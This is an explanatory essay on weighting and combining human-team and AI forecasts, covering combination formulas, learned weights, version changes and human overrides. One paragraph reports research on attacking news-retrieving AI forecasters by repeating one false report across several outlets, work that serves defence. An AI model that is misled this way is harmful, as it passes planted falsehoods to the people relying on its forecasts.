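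This matters most for long-range questions, which tend to be harder to predict. A wrong weight may barely affect an office's average score on these questions, because the score depends mostly on luck. But it can still change the ceasefire forecast from 60% to 45%, and so change the decision about monitors.

Shared luck also makes a high correlation weaker evidence that forecasters think alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but the comparison is unreliable unless the people answered questions whose outcomes depended on luck to a similar degree.

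Luck can explain only part of the correlation here, though. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, so luck could have produced a correlation of only about 0.5. The rest came from things the models missed together, possibly including recent news, since Spiro gave them only the question and its background. Today's forecasting agents search for news, so their errors may overlap less with one another's and more with those of well-informed people.

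### Adding a forecast of uncertain quality

The formula assumes that the office knows how accurate both sources are, but it rarely knows this about a new AI system. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Yewon Byun and Bryan Wilder study a person who knows how her own forecasts relate to outcomes but is unsure about the AI's. She can easily compare the AI's forecasts with her own, since that requires no outcomes, but it is hard to learn how closely the AI's forecasts match outcomes.

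If she knew this, she could benefit from any information in the AI's forecast that hers lacked, giving the AI a negative weight if necessary. Otherwise, she might give it a positive weight when it should be negative, and make her forecast worse. Byun and Wilder therefore look for a weight that improves her forecast in every case she considers plausible.

Their condition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ the highest plausible covariance between the human's errors and the AI's. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in outcomes that the human forecast explains, after correction for any consistent tendency to go too high or too low. A positive AI weight that is guaranteed to help exists if and only if

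γ < δ(1 − *R*²).

Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1, the human's forecast explains 60% of it, and the AI's forecast has a covariance of at least 0.5 with the truth. The covariance between their errors has to be below 0.2, or below 0.05 if the human explains 90% of the variance. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth is enough, because the AI adds useful information without repeating the human's mistakes.

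The largest guaranteed reduction in mean squared error is (δ(1 − *R*²) − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts. In the first example, with an AI variance of 1, the reduction is 0.04 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.01 when their covariance is 0.1. The human's own mean squared error is 0.40, so this modest covariance lowers the guaranteed reduction from 10% to 2.5% of that error.

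Byun and Wilder tested whether real forecasts meet the condition by comparing human and AI errors on ForecastBench questions and on predicted effect sizes for 43 social science survey experiments. The correlation was 0.963 for GPT-5 on ForecastBench and 0.216 for the smaller GPT-5-mini on the experiments. Part of this difference is probably due to chance in the outcomes, which pushes human and AI errors in the same direction. Chance plays a larger role on ForecastBench, where an outcome is usually 0 or 1, than in the experiments, where the measured effect is an average over many respondents.

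The ForecastBench result has a more serious problem. The reported mean squared error is 0.514 for the human experts and 0.451 for GPT-5, but answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Superforecasters' published scores on the benchmark are far better than 0.25. Byun and Wilder's appendix describes 181 questions and 7,383 human forecasts, lists the prompts and breaks down the results by topic, but doesn't explain the experts' score of 0.514.

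One possible explanation is that some outcomes were coded backwards or matched to the wrong questions. Prompting GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable prediction", in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, reduced its error from 0.451 to 0.216, as would happen if many of the recorded outcomes were reversed. A regression could hide the mistake by reversing the forecasts too, and the human error does fall to 0.154 after Byun and Wilder recalibrate the forecasts. Reversed outcomes would also inflate the error correlation, because two good forecasters would both appear to be badly wrong in the same direction.

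An office should therefore not use the 0.963 correlation to set weights. Taken at face value, the ForecastBench figures would give the human a weight of roughly minus one third. For yes-or-no questions, the correlation of about 0.82 implied by the AIA Forecaster results is a safer starting point, although it comes from comparing an AI with a market rather than with a team of experts.

The survey experiments have no such anomaly, and they show how a less accurate AI can contribute more to a combined forecast. With the ordinary prompt, the human mean squared error was 0.0104, the AI's was 0.0285 and the correlation was 0.216. The contrarian prompt raised the AI's error to 0.0351 but lowered the correlation to −0.338. Under the weight formula, these changes raise the AI's best weight from about 0.21 to 0.29.

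Recalibrating the human forecasts halved their error, to 0.00524. Adding the AI with a cautious weight brought a modest further reduction of 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative. Telling the model to predict human errors and correct for them lowered the correlation only to 0.175. Byun and Wilder conclude that prompting is an unreliable way to get complementary forecasts and that developers may have to train models to produce them.

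Weights that work on one topic may also fail on another. When Byun and Wilder fitted weights to the other survey topics and applied them to experiments on immigration attitudes, the mean squared error was about six times as high as with weights fitted to that topic. For experiments on issue framing, the error was only about 2% higher.

The condition for a guaranteed gain also applies with the roles reversed, for example when an office has an AI with a well-established record and is unsure how good a new human team is. Adding the team is then guaranteed to help only if the covariance between their errors is less than δ(1 − *R*²), where δ now describes the team and *R*² the AI. As the AI improves, 1 − *R*² shrinks, so a smaller covariance is enough to remove the guarantee.

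## Learning the weights from track records

To use the formula for the best weights, an office must know how much more accurate one source is than the other, which it can only estimate from resolved questions. Weights estimated this way often produce worse forecasts than a plain average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name Stock and Watson introduced in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes and found that the best ones often adapted little or not at all to past results. *Forecast combinations* reports the same pattern in studies going back to the 1980s.

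### How a small sample misleads

Suppose the ministry has 40 resolved questions, including the ceasefire. On the other 39, the human team and the AI had the same total Brier score. Across all 40, their forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, for a mean squared disagreement of 0.01. On the ceasefire, the humans said 30% and the AI said 60%. A single event that could easily have gone either way then almost decides who has the final word, because the formula gives the human team a weight of 0.09 on future questions if the ceasefire holds and 0.84 if it collapses.

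The problem is general. If luck contributes *L* to everyone's Brier score, *D* is the mean squared disagreement and *n* is the number of resolved questions, the estimated weight has a standard error (the typical size of its error from chance) of about

√(*L* / (*nD*)).

If *L* is 0.10 and *D* is 0.01, the standard error is 0.5 for 40 questions, 0.32 for 100 and 0.1 for 1,000. Sensible weights lie between 0 and 1, so an estimate from 40 questions is almost useless.

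The accuracy lost is the squared error in the weight times *D*, which averages *L*/*n*, or 0.0025 for 40 questions. If the best human weight is 0.3, equal weights lose only 0.0004, and estimated weights need about 250 resolved questions to match that. Keeping the estimate between 0 and 1 reduces the expected loss with 40 questions to about 0.0012, which is still three times the loss from equal weights.

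Smith and Wallis gave essentially this explanation in 2009: when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them adds more error than it removes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions changes in the process behind the data as another cause, since weights fitted to the past then no longer suit the present.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the simple average's apparent success to the tests that researchers use to compare methods. These tests can have low power, which means they often miss real differences and make the simple average look as good as anything else. The paper also shows that more efficient ways of estimating the weights, where feasible, can avoid the problem. If this is right, learned weights are better than their reputation. But an office with 40 results still couldn't tell whether its learned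 weights were helping.

Estimation error also complicates the advice to take error correlations into account. In theory, ignoring them gives the human too much weight when the AI is much more accurate. Yet *Forecast combinations* reports that in large tests, weights that ignored correlations did better than weights based on estimated correlations, because the estimates were so poor.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* illustrates why a set of weights that scores well may mean little. The researchers tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, and used the same 113 questions to choose the best mix and to score it. On a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100, dropping Grok 4 from the winning mix lowered the score by about 1.7 points, but dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers calculated no confidence intervals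 and treat the exact sizes of these drops as only indicative.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, 2022) finds that learned weights can help when some forecasters have a stable record of doing well. It recommends an equally weighted median when forecasters' relative accuracy keeps changing.

### A method that learns cautiously

Tiwari and colleagues designed a method that relies on learned weights only as far as the data justify. It starts with an outside forecast, which may come from a market, a forecasting crowd or a set of statistical models. Four language models then forecast the same question independently. They receive the question, the date and the resolution criteria, but not the outside forecast.

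The method first fits one overall set of weights for the outside forecast and the four models. It chooses the weights that would have produced the smallest squared error on questions whose outcomes were known by the date of the new forecast. The weights add up to one, but individual weights can be negative, and about a fifth were.

It then fits separate weights for each of nine sources of questions, such as Polymarket or the forecasting crowd INFER. Since some sources have few resolved questions, it blends each source's own weights with the overall ones. If the source has *n* resolved questions, its own weights count for

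*n* / (*n* + 50)

of the blend. Suppose the overall weight for the language models is 0.10, but 25 questions from one source point to 0.40. The source's own estimate counts for 25/75, or one third, so the models get 0.20. With 450 questions from that source, they would get 0.37.

The method then recalibrates the combined forecast. For example, if events with combined forecasts of about 70% had happened 80% of the time, it would raise a new forecast of 70% to about 80%. It learns this correction from past combined forecasts, each calculated with the weights available at the time, and makes no correction until it has 150 of them.

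When fewer than 150 questions have resolved overall, the method falls back on the outside forecast unchanged. If it has enough questions overall but none from a particular source, it uses the overall weights for that source. Relying on the outside forecast made sense here because the language models were clearly less accurate. An office whose AI is about as accurate as its human team would do better to fall back on equal weights.

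Tiwari and colleagues replayed 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions in order of date, with these results.

| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with outside forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outside forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | – |
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Best mix of the four models | 0.0873 | 15.30% worse |
| Combination with one set of weights | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
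| Combination with weights by source | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |
| Most accurate machine-learning alternative | 0.0730 | 3.57% better |

The best language model was much worse than the outside forecast, but including the models still improved that forecast by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). An office that dropped its AI for being less accurate would have missed this gain. The same reasoning applies to dropping a human team that has become less accurate than its AI.

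The bottom rows also fit the combination puzzle. The machine-learning alternative could use the length of the forecast, the spread between the models and many other inputs, yet its advantage over the simpler method was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the benefit of separate weights for each source, 0.0011 Brier points, is uncertain, because its confidence interval includes gains smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

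### How much the AI adds to a market or a crowd

The language models contributed most where few people had forecast. Tiwari and colleagues divided 4,454 market and crowd questions into quarters by participation, measured by trading volume or by the number of traders or forecasters. The models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation, then fell to 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03 as participation rose. If the outside forecast on the ceasefire is 30% and the models' forecast is 60%, a weight of 0.20 produces 36% and a weight of 0.03 produces 31%. The researchers did not vary participation experimentally, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern. But one would expect this pattern if large crowds' forecasts already reflect most of the information a model would add. A ministry's handful of analysts probably resembles a small crowd more than a busy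 market, so an AI should have more to add there.

A later test on 1,173 new questions was inconclusive. The gain was 0.0023 Brier points, almost the same as the 0.0025 in the main test, but the interval included zero, running from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The researchers estimate that they needed about 1,800 separate events to confirm a gain of this size, but they had 947.

An office shouldn't copy these weights, because the models were small and could not search for news. They came from the gpt-oss and Llama families, and their training data ended by June 2024, although some questions dated from as late as December 2025. A current forecasting agent would have far more information about each question. Its forecasts might deserve more weight because they are more accurate, or less because they repeat information already reflected in the market.

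Results for models with access to search vary. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four recent models search results on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. On 144 resolved questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.176 and the best model scored 0.217. Averaging the models did no better than the best single one, and even a blend weighted towards the market was less accurate than the market alone. This suggests the models had little to add to the price, as on the busiest questions in Tiwari and colleagues' data.

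*AIA Forecaster* describes a stronger system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news and forecast separately, a supervising agent investigates their disagreements, and a final correction moves the result away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. Simply taking the mean of the ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140, and the median and a trimmed mean scored within 0.0002 of that.

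When the researchers combined the AI's forecasts with market prices, they used very different amounts of data to fit the AI's weight. The weight of 0.33 for heavily traded markets comes from 1,610 forecasts, although these covered only 322 markets at five dates each. The weight of 0.87 for ForecastBench's market questions comes from 76 questions, which helps explain its wide confidence interval and why the fitted combination did worse than the AI alone.

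The 0.87 is also hard to interpret because the AI's forecast seems to have already included the market's information. The AI's score of 0.075 in that comparison matches its score when the researchers gave it the market price, while without the price it scored 0.085. The market may therefore have contributed more than 13% of the result.

### Recording the forecasts before comparing them

Tiwari and colleagues reran all 4,974 questions to test what happens when language models see the outside forecast before making their own.

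| | Models forecast independently | Models see outside forecast first |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Average gap from outside forecast | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Models' weight in the combination | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Complementary value, in Brier points | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

After seeing the human forecast, the models became more accurate on their own but less useful in the combined forecast. This was probably because they partly copied the human number, although the researchers do not claim that copying explains the whole drop in usefulness. An office that judged its AI only by the AI's own score would think that sharing the human forecast had helped.

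If a formula will combine the forecasts, the human team and the AI should therefore each record a forecast before seeing the other's. The office can then reveal both and ask for revised forecasts, but it should store the revised ones separately, because a weight learned from independent forecasts is wrong for them. In this experiment, the right weight for the models fell by half once they had seen the outside forecast.

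Some evidence supports showing a model the existing forecast before it makes its own. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words company executives would say in calls with investors. Language models produced better-calibrated forecasts when the researchers gave them the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, and combining these forecasts with the market price improved them further. So a model that has seen the price can still add information to it.

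AIA Forecaster's improvement from 0.085 to 0.075 is stronger evidence. The market alone scored 0.096, so a plain average of the market and the AI's independent forecast would have matched 0.075 only if the two had typically differed by about 25 percentage points, an unusually large gap. On these 76 questions, a capable AI probably made better use of the price than an average would have. An office can check whether this holds for its own AI by scoring both the independent and the revised forecasts, but only if it collects the independent forecast before showing the AI the price.

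### Weighting by confidence

Like SAGE's skill weights, weights from track records don't depend on how sure a forecaster is about a particular question. An analyst who has spoken to a negotiator may know a lot about the ceasefire and very little about next month's inflation figure. Weighting by confidence can account for this difference.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested combining human and machine judgments on a neuroscience task. Experts and language models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results, and tried to pick the real one. The experts made 503 judgments across 100 pairs of abstracts and rated their confidence on a slider. The models were three versions of Llama 2, all somewhat more accurate than the humans.

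Nobody asked the models how confident they were. The researchers measured how surprising each version was as a piece of text, given everything the model had learned. They counted the less surprising version as the model's choice and the size of the difference as its confidence. They then combined the judgments with

log-odds that the first version is real = *b*₀ + *b*ₕ*x*ₕ + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ.

*x*ₕ and *x*ₘ are the human's and the model's confidence, positive for choosing the first version and negative for choosing the second. The researchers fitted the *b* values to past cases, so the method still needs a track record. Suppose confidence runs from 0 to 1, *b*₀ is 0, *b*ₕ is 1 and *b*ₘ is 2. If the human chooses the first version with confidence 0.9 and the model chooses the second with confidence 0.2, the log-odds that the first version is real are 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance. The combined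 result favors the human's choice, despite the human's smaller *b*, because the model's confidence was so low.

Adding a human improved every team of models in the test, but it no longer helped reliably when the researchers ignored confidence and used only the choices. The experts were right 82% of the time when their confidence was high, 67% when it was moderate and 63% when it was low. In a second task, recognising objects in blurred images, human–machine teams did equally well without the confidence ratings. The researchers chose abstracts on which the models were only moderately ahead, and they warn that a far superior AI could leave the human with nothing to add.

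*Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's summary of this work, says the method requires only that each teammate can express confidence. This is too optimistic for language models that state their confidence in words. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence showed when it would beat the outside forecast. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen win had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen loss, which is 0.5 for a coin toss. The four models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50, so it was useless or slightly misleading. Asking a model directly whether it would beat the outside forecast gave 0.59, and an estimate based mainly on past results gave 0.68.

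The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Yáñez and colleagues measured confidence from the models' internal calculations and used it to predict whether an answer was right. Tiwari and colleagues used confidence stated in words to predict whether one forecast would beat another. This is harder because a model's high confidence can be justified on an easy question that the market also forecasts well. A probability also expresses confidence, since a forecaster who says 95% is surer than one who says 60%. An extra rating helps only if it adds something the probability doesn't show, such as whether the forecaster has inside information.

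An office could easily ask its analysts for such a rating, but it should leave the rating out of the weights until past results show that the analysts' high-confidence forecasts improve the combination more than their other forecasts do. It should apply the same test to the AI's ratings, which Tiwari and colleagues' results suggest are less likely to pass.

### When a new version replaces the old one

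When a developer releases a new version of an AI system, the old version's track record becomes weaker evidence about the system in use. This can happen before an office has learned much. Tao and colleagues collected their questions over two weeks in September 2026, and by the time they wrote up the results, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. They added it as an unranked extra, and its score of 0.208 was so close to those of the top three models that the differences could be due to chance.

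Changing a model's tools can matter as much as changing the model itself. When Tao and colleagues kept the same model but switched the search service that supplied its evidence, its Brier score changed by up to 0.043. The four models they ranked differed by only 0.027 when they all used the same service. An office should therefore treat a model with a new search tool as a new version, even if the model's name stays the same.

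The new version's track record has to come from questions that are still open, because a system that searches the web may find the answers to old ones. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking the search services to return only pages from before the forecast date. One service's results still practically revealed the outcome of 92% of the questions. A model using those results scored 0.080, far better than it or the market did on live questions.

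Statisticians have several ways to set weights when forecasters' relative accuracy may change. *Forecast combinations* describes methods, some of which Bates and Granger proposed in 1969, that use only recent results or give older ones progressively less weight. These methods help if relative accuracy does change, but otherwise they throw away useful data and make the weights less stable. *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (2019) proposes updating the weights every week of the flu season, using only that season's data and pulling the weights towards equality. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), Su, Guo and Zhang pull the weights towards a starting set that can reflect past accuracy or the decision-maker's judgment. Their method beat the standard alternatives on a survey of economists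 in which forecasters came and went. It also gives less weight to forecasts far from the group's average, but this can't help a team with only two forecasts, because both are equally far from their average.

### An updating rule

An office could combine these ideas in a simple rule. It starts with equal weights, moves away from them slowly as results arrive, and halves the value of old results whenever the AI system changes. The AI's weight is

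½ + *T* / (2*D*(*n* + 250)).

*T* is the AI's total lead so far, which is the human team's Brier score minus the AI's, summed over all resolved questions. *n* is the number of resolved questions, and *D* is the mean squared disagreement. If the result is outside 0 to 1, the office uses the nearer limit.

Adding 250 to *n* has the same effect as starting with 250 imaginary questions on which the human team and the AI tied. The earlier calculation gives 250 for an office whose human and AI forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points and whose best weights are probably about 0.2 away from equal. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 points, the office can learn the best weight from fewer real questions, and about 60 imaginary ones are enough.

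When a new version arrives, the office halves both *T* and *n*. Between releases, it counts all results equally, because discounting old results when nothing has changed would lose useful evidence. The table covers two releases at the ministry, with *D* at 0.01. The last column shows the combined forecast each weight gives when the human forecast is 30% and the AI forecast is 60%.

| Stage | *n* | *T* | AI weight | Combined forecast |
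|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with version A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 150 results; A leads by 0.004 on average | 150 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 47% |
| Version B replaces A | 75 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 46% |
| 100 results; B leads by 0.008 | 175 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 49% |
| Version C replaces B | 87.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 47% |
| 100 results; humans lead by 0.003 | 187.5 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 46% |

Version B's 100 results alone would give an AI weight of 0.90, but with a standard error of 0.32, so the rule moves the weight only to 0.63. If 0.90 later proves correct, using 0.63 will have worsened the Brier score by only 0.0007 points per question. Version C does worse than the human team, perhaps because of a fault in its search tool. Its own results alone would give a weight of 0.35, while counting all 350 results equally would give 0.59. The rule gives 0.53, which takes C's poor start into account without relying entirely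 on 100 questions.

When version B arrives, halving the old record lowers the AI's weight from 0.58 to 0.55, even though new versions are usually better than old ones. The weight moves back towards its starting point because the office has less evidence. To lose less of it, the office can run both versions on the same open questions for a few weeks and compare their forecasts without waiting for outcomes. If the two versions give nearly the same probabilities, the office can keep 90% of the old record instead of half. If they disagree widely, it should keep less. The same reasoning applies when experienced analysts leave the human team.

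Frequent releases also limit how much an office can learn. If it collects 100 results between releases and halves *n* at each one, *n* never exceeds 200. The results can then move the weight at most 200/450, or 44%, of the way from its starting point to the value they support, so the starting point matters more than the results. Equal weights are a reasonable start for a team of top forecasters working with a leading AI system. If the analysts have no record of unusual accuracy and the AI has matched top forecasters in public tournaments, the office could replace the ½ in the rule with 0.6 or 0.7, as long as it chooses the figure before seeing the forecasts and writes down its reasons.

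## Human overrides, tie-breaks and AI combiners

A formula built on past results can't account for a decisive fact that isn't among its inputs. Meehl's cinema-goer with a broken leg is the classic example used to argue that a person should be able to override the forecast in such cases.

The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, nearly settles the question, and is unavailable to the model. People usually want to override a forecast because of weaker evidence. A report that one commander is ignoring orders may be false, may not matter much to the ceasefire, and may already be in the newspapers an AI agent has read.

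### Broken legs and AI agents that read the news

Suppose the AI gives the ceasefire a 60% chance of holding, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The ministry's team leader then learns that one side is moving artillery back to the front. She thinks this is ten times as likely if the ceasefire will collapse as if it will hold. If the AI doesn't know about the artillery, the odds should fall to 0.15 to 1, a 13% chance, but if it has already allowed for the artillery, the forecast should stay at 60%.

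When she can't tell whether the AI missed the fact, she should average the two figures, weighted by how likely it is that it did. If she is 90% sure the AI missed it, her forecast should be about 18%. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance, it should be about 51%. If the AI is an agent that searches the news, she can be 90% sure it missed the fact only when the information is private or very recent.

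She can often check this, because many agents list their sources, and if the fact isn't secret, she can give it to the AI and run the forecast again. But *EvolveCast* (2025), which *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) summarises, found that large language models usually revise their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives, and do so inconsistently. A person may therefore be right to change a forecast more than the AI does after important news, even if both have read it.

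The news can also be wrong. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests attacks on AI forecasters that retrieve news articles. Someone who knows that five outlets have copied one false report has a good reason to override an AI that counted them as five independent sources. These tests used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the leading agents may be harder to mislead.

In one of the paper's control tests, the researchers ran the same AI forecaster twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed. Its forecasts differed by six percentage points on average between runs, even though each was the median of five attempts. A stronger AI's forecasts may vary less, but an office should find out how much its own AI's forecasts vary between runs before it lets anyone change them by three points.

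Nobody seems to have measured how much private knowledge adds to a forecast from an agent that searches the news. The closest field evidence comes from a large retail experiment by Revilla and colleagues, described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. Automated forecasts did best when demand was highly uncertain and the horizon was short, while human involvement helped in stable conditions over long horizons. This is the opposite of what the broken-leg argument might suggest, since unusual events should be more common when demand is uncertain. But people may also react to the many false signals that uncertain conditions produce.

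### What happened when planners adjusted forecasts

The best evidence on routine overrides comes from Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where software forecast the sales of individual products and planners could then change the forecasts. The changes improved average accuracy in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

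*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Three of the companies made drugs, food and household goods, and their planners changed 61% to 92% of the monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer whose planners changed 8% to 14% of the weekly forecasts, depending on the product group. Staff from sales, marketing and production usually agreed the changes in a meeting. The table shows the median error of the changed forecasts as a percentage of actual sales.

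| Change | Error before | Error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The retailer's planners doubled the typical error when they raised a forecast. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the average error from 29% to 40%, because some increases were far too large. After an increase, the final forecast was too high 66% of the time at the manufacturers and 83% at the retailer. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. A ministry that negotiated a ceasefire probably hopes it will hold, just as a sales team hopes for high sales.

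Small changes were often little better than guesses. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by less than the median amount, sales exceeded the software's figure only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for larger increases. People probably make large changes when they know something definite, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when a number just looks wrong.

A strict upper limit on the size of overrides would block many of the most useful changes. But the planners' bias also grew with the size of the change, so they overreacted most to the information they considered most important. A better rule would discourage small changes and require a second opinion on large ones.

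The software in these companies was also easy to improve on. It used simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they reduced the median error from 25.0% to 20.9%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have reduced it to 14.7%. Some of the benefit of human judgment in the study therefore came from correcting poor forecasts that a modern system might not make.

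### Why people want to make changes

People may insist on an override even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In a thesis abstract quoted in *Overcoming algorithm aversion (by making it protean)*, the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst reports that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They become reluctant to use the algorithm even if they have seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

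Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's forecasts reduces algorithm aversion. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, and paid them for accuracy. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. According to the abstract, this was true even when the researchers severely restricted the changes.

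Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to the wide use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. This and the finding that people distrust algorithms could both be right if people start out trusting algorithms and become wary after seeing them fail. A forecasting AI will fail visibly and often, since even if it is perfectly calibrated, about 20 of every 100 events it gives an 80% chance will not happen.

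Small changes to a correct probability do little harm to the expected Brier score. If 60% is correct and someone changes it to 65%, the expected score gets worse by 0.05², or 0.0025. A 20-point change would make it worse by 0.04, 16 times as much. If the AI beats the team's own forecasts by 0.02 and the team would otherwise refuse to use it, allowing five-point changes is worth the lost accuracy. If the staff already accept the AI, allowing them loses accuracy without any benefit.

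By the same arithmetic, an override improves the expected score only if the true chance is closer to the new figure than to the old one. Moving a forecast from 60% to 40% helps only if the true chance is below 50%, so someone can be right that 60% is too high and still make the forecast worse.

### When a person decides after seeing the AI's answer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average results divided by the usual spread of results.

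People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which one was better. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone were right about 81% of bird pictures, and with the AI they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, the people who can use an override well are mostly those who are still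 more accurate than the AI.

The comparison is demanding because an office doesn't always know beforehand whether its people or its AI will do better. Most of the experiments asked people to choose between fixed options, so the losses may be different when people estimate probabilities.

Later evidence for the finding is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappears in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that people were learning to work with AI. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. In the 171 results that included the AI working alone, they found a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of people alone and AI alone. Across all 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53.

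The new analysis may contain errors, because AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It suggests that teams could avoid the loss by having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. Combinations that worked this way did better, although other differences between the studies could explain this. In forecasting, the person might supply facts that the AI can't find and leave the probability to a formula.

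People sometimes follow AI advice when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them incorrect readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A better AI can also weaken the human check on it. The paper cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

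People also reject advice that is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined ten sets of decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. People usually kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time. When it wrongly disagreed, the person kept the right answer 80% of the time.

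### A second person as tie-breaker

In the hybrid confirmation tree, people don't have to judge the AI's advice, because neither the first person nor the tie-breaker sees its answer. Berger and colleagues found that the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice across the ten sets.

The AI and the first person disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. The table uses these rounded figures to estimate how many of the 34 cases each method would get right.

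| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right (21 cases) | AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody, and the AI's answer stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The second person did better than the first, probably because only the first had an earlier answer to defend. But on these averages, calling in a second person was no more accurate than always siding with the AI.

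None of the ten sets involved forecasting world events, but an earlier test of the tree did. Berger and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of three people on two sets of geopolitical questions. They counted a person's forecast as a yes if it was above 50%, and for the machine they used the cutoff that made the tree most accurate. The results were similar when they chose the cutoff on some questions and tested it on others. The first set had 52 questions from IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with forecasts from 111 online workers and a statistical model. The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% fewer human answers. The second set had 422 ForecastBench questions, with forecasts from 500 members of the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The tree was 4.5 points more accurate than the vote on this set.

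The tree also beat votes of up to 15 people in both sets, but it was less accurate than the machine alone. The same was true of the study's other four sets, which covered skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest.

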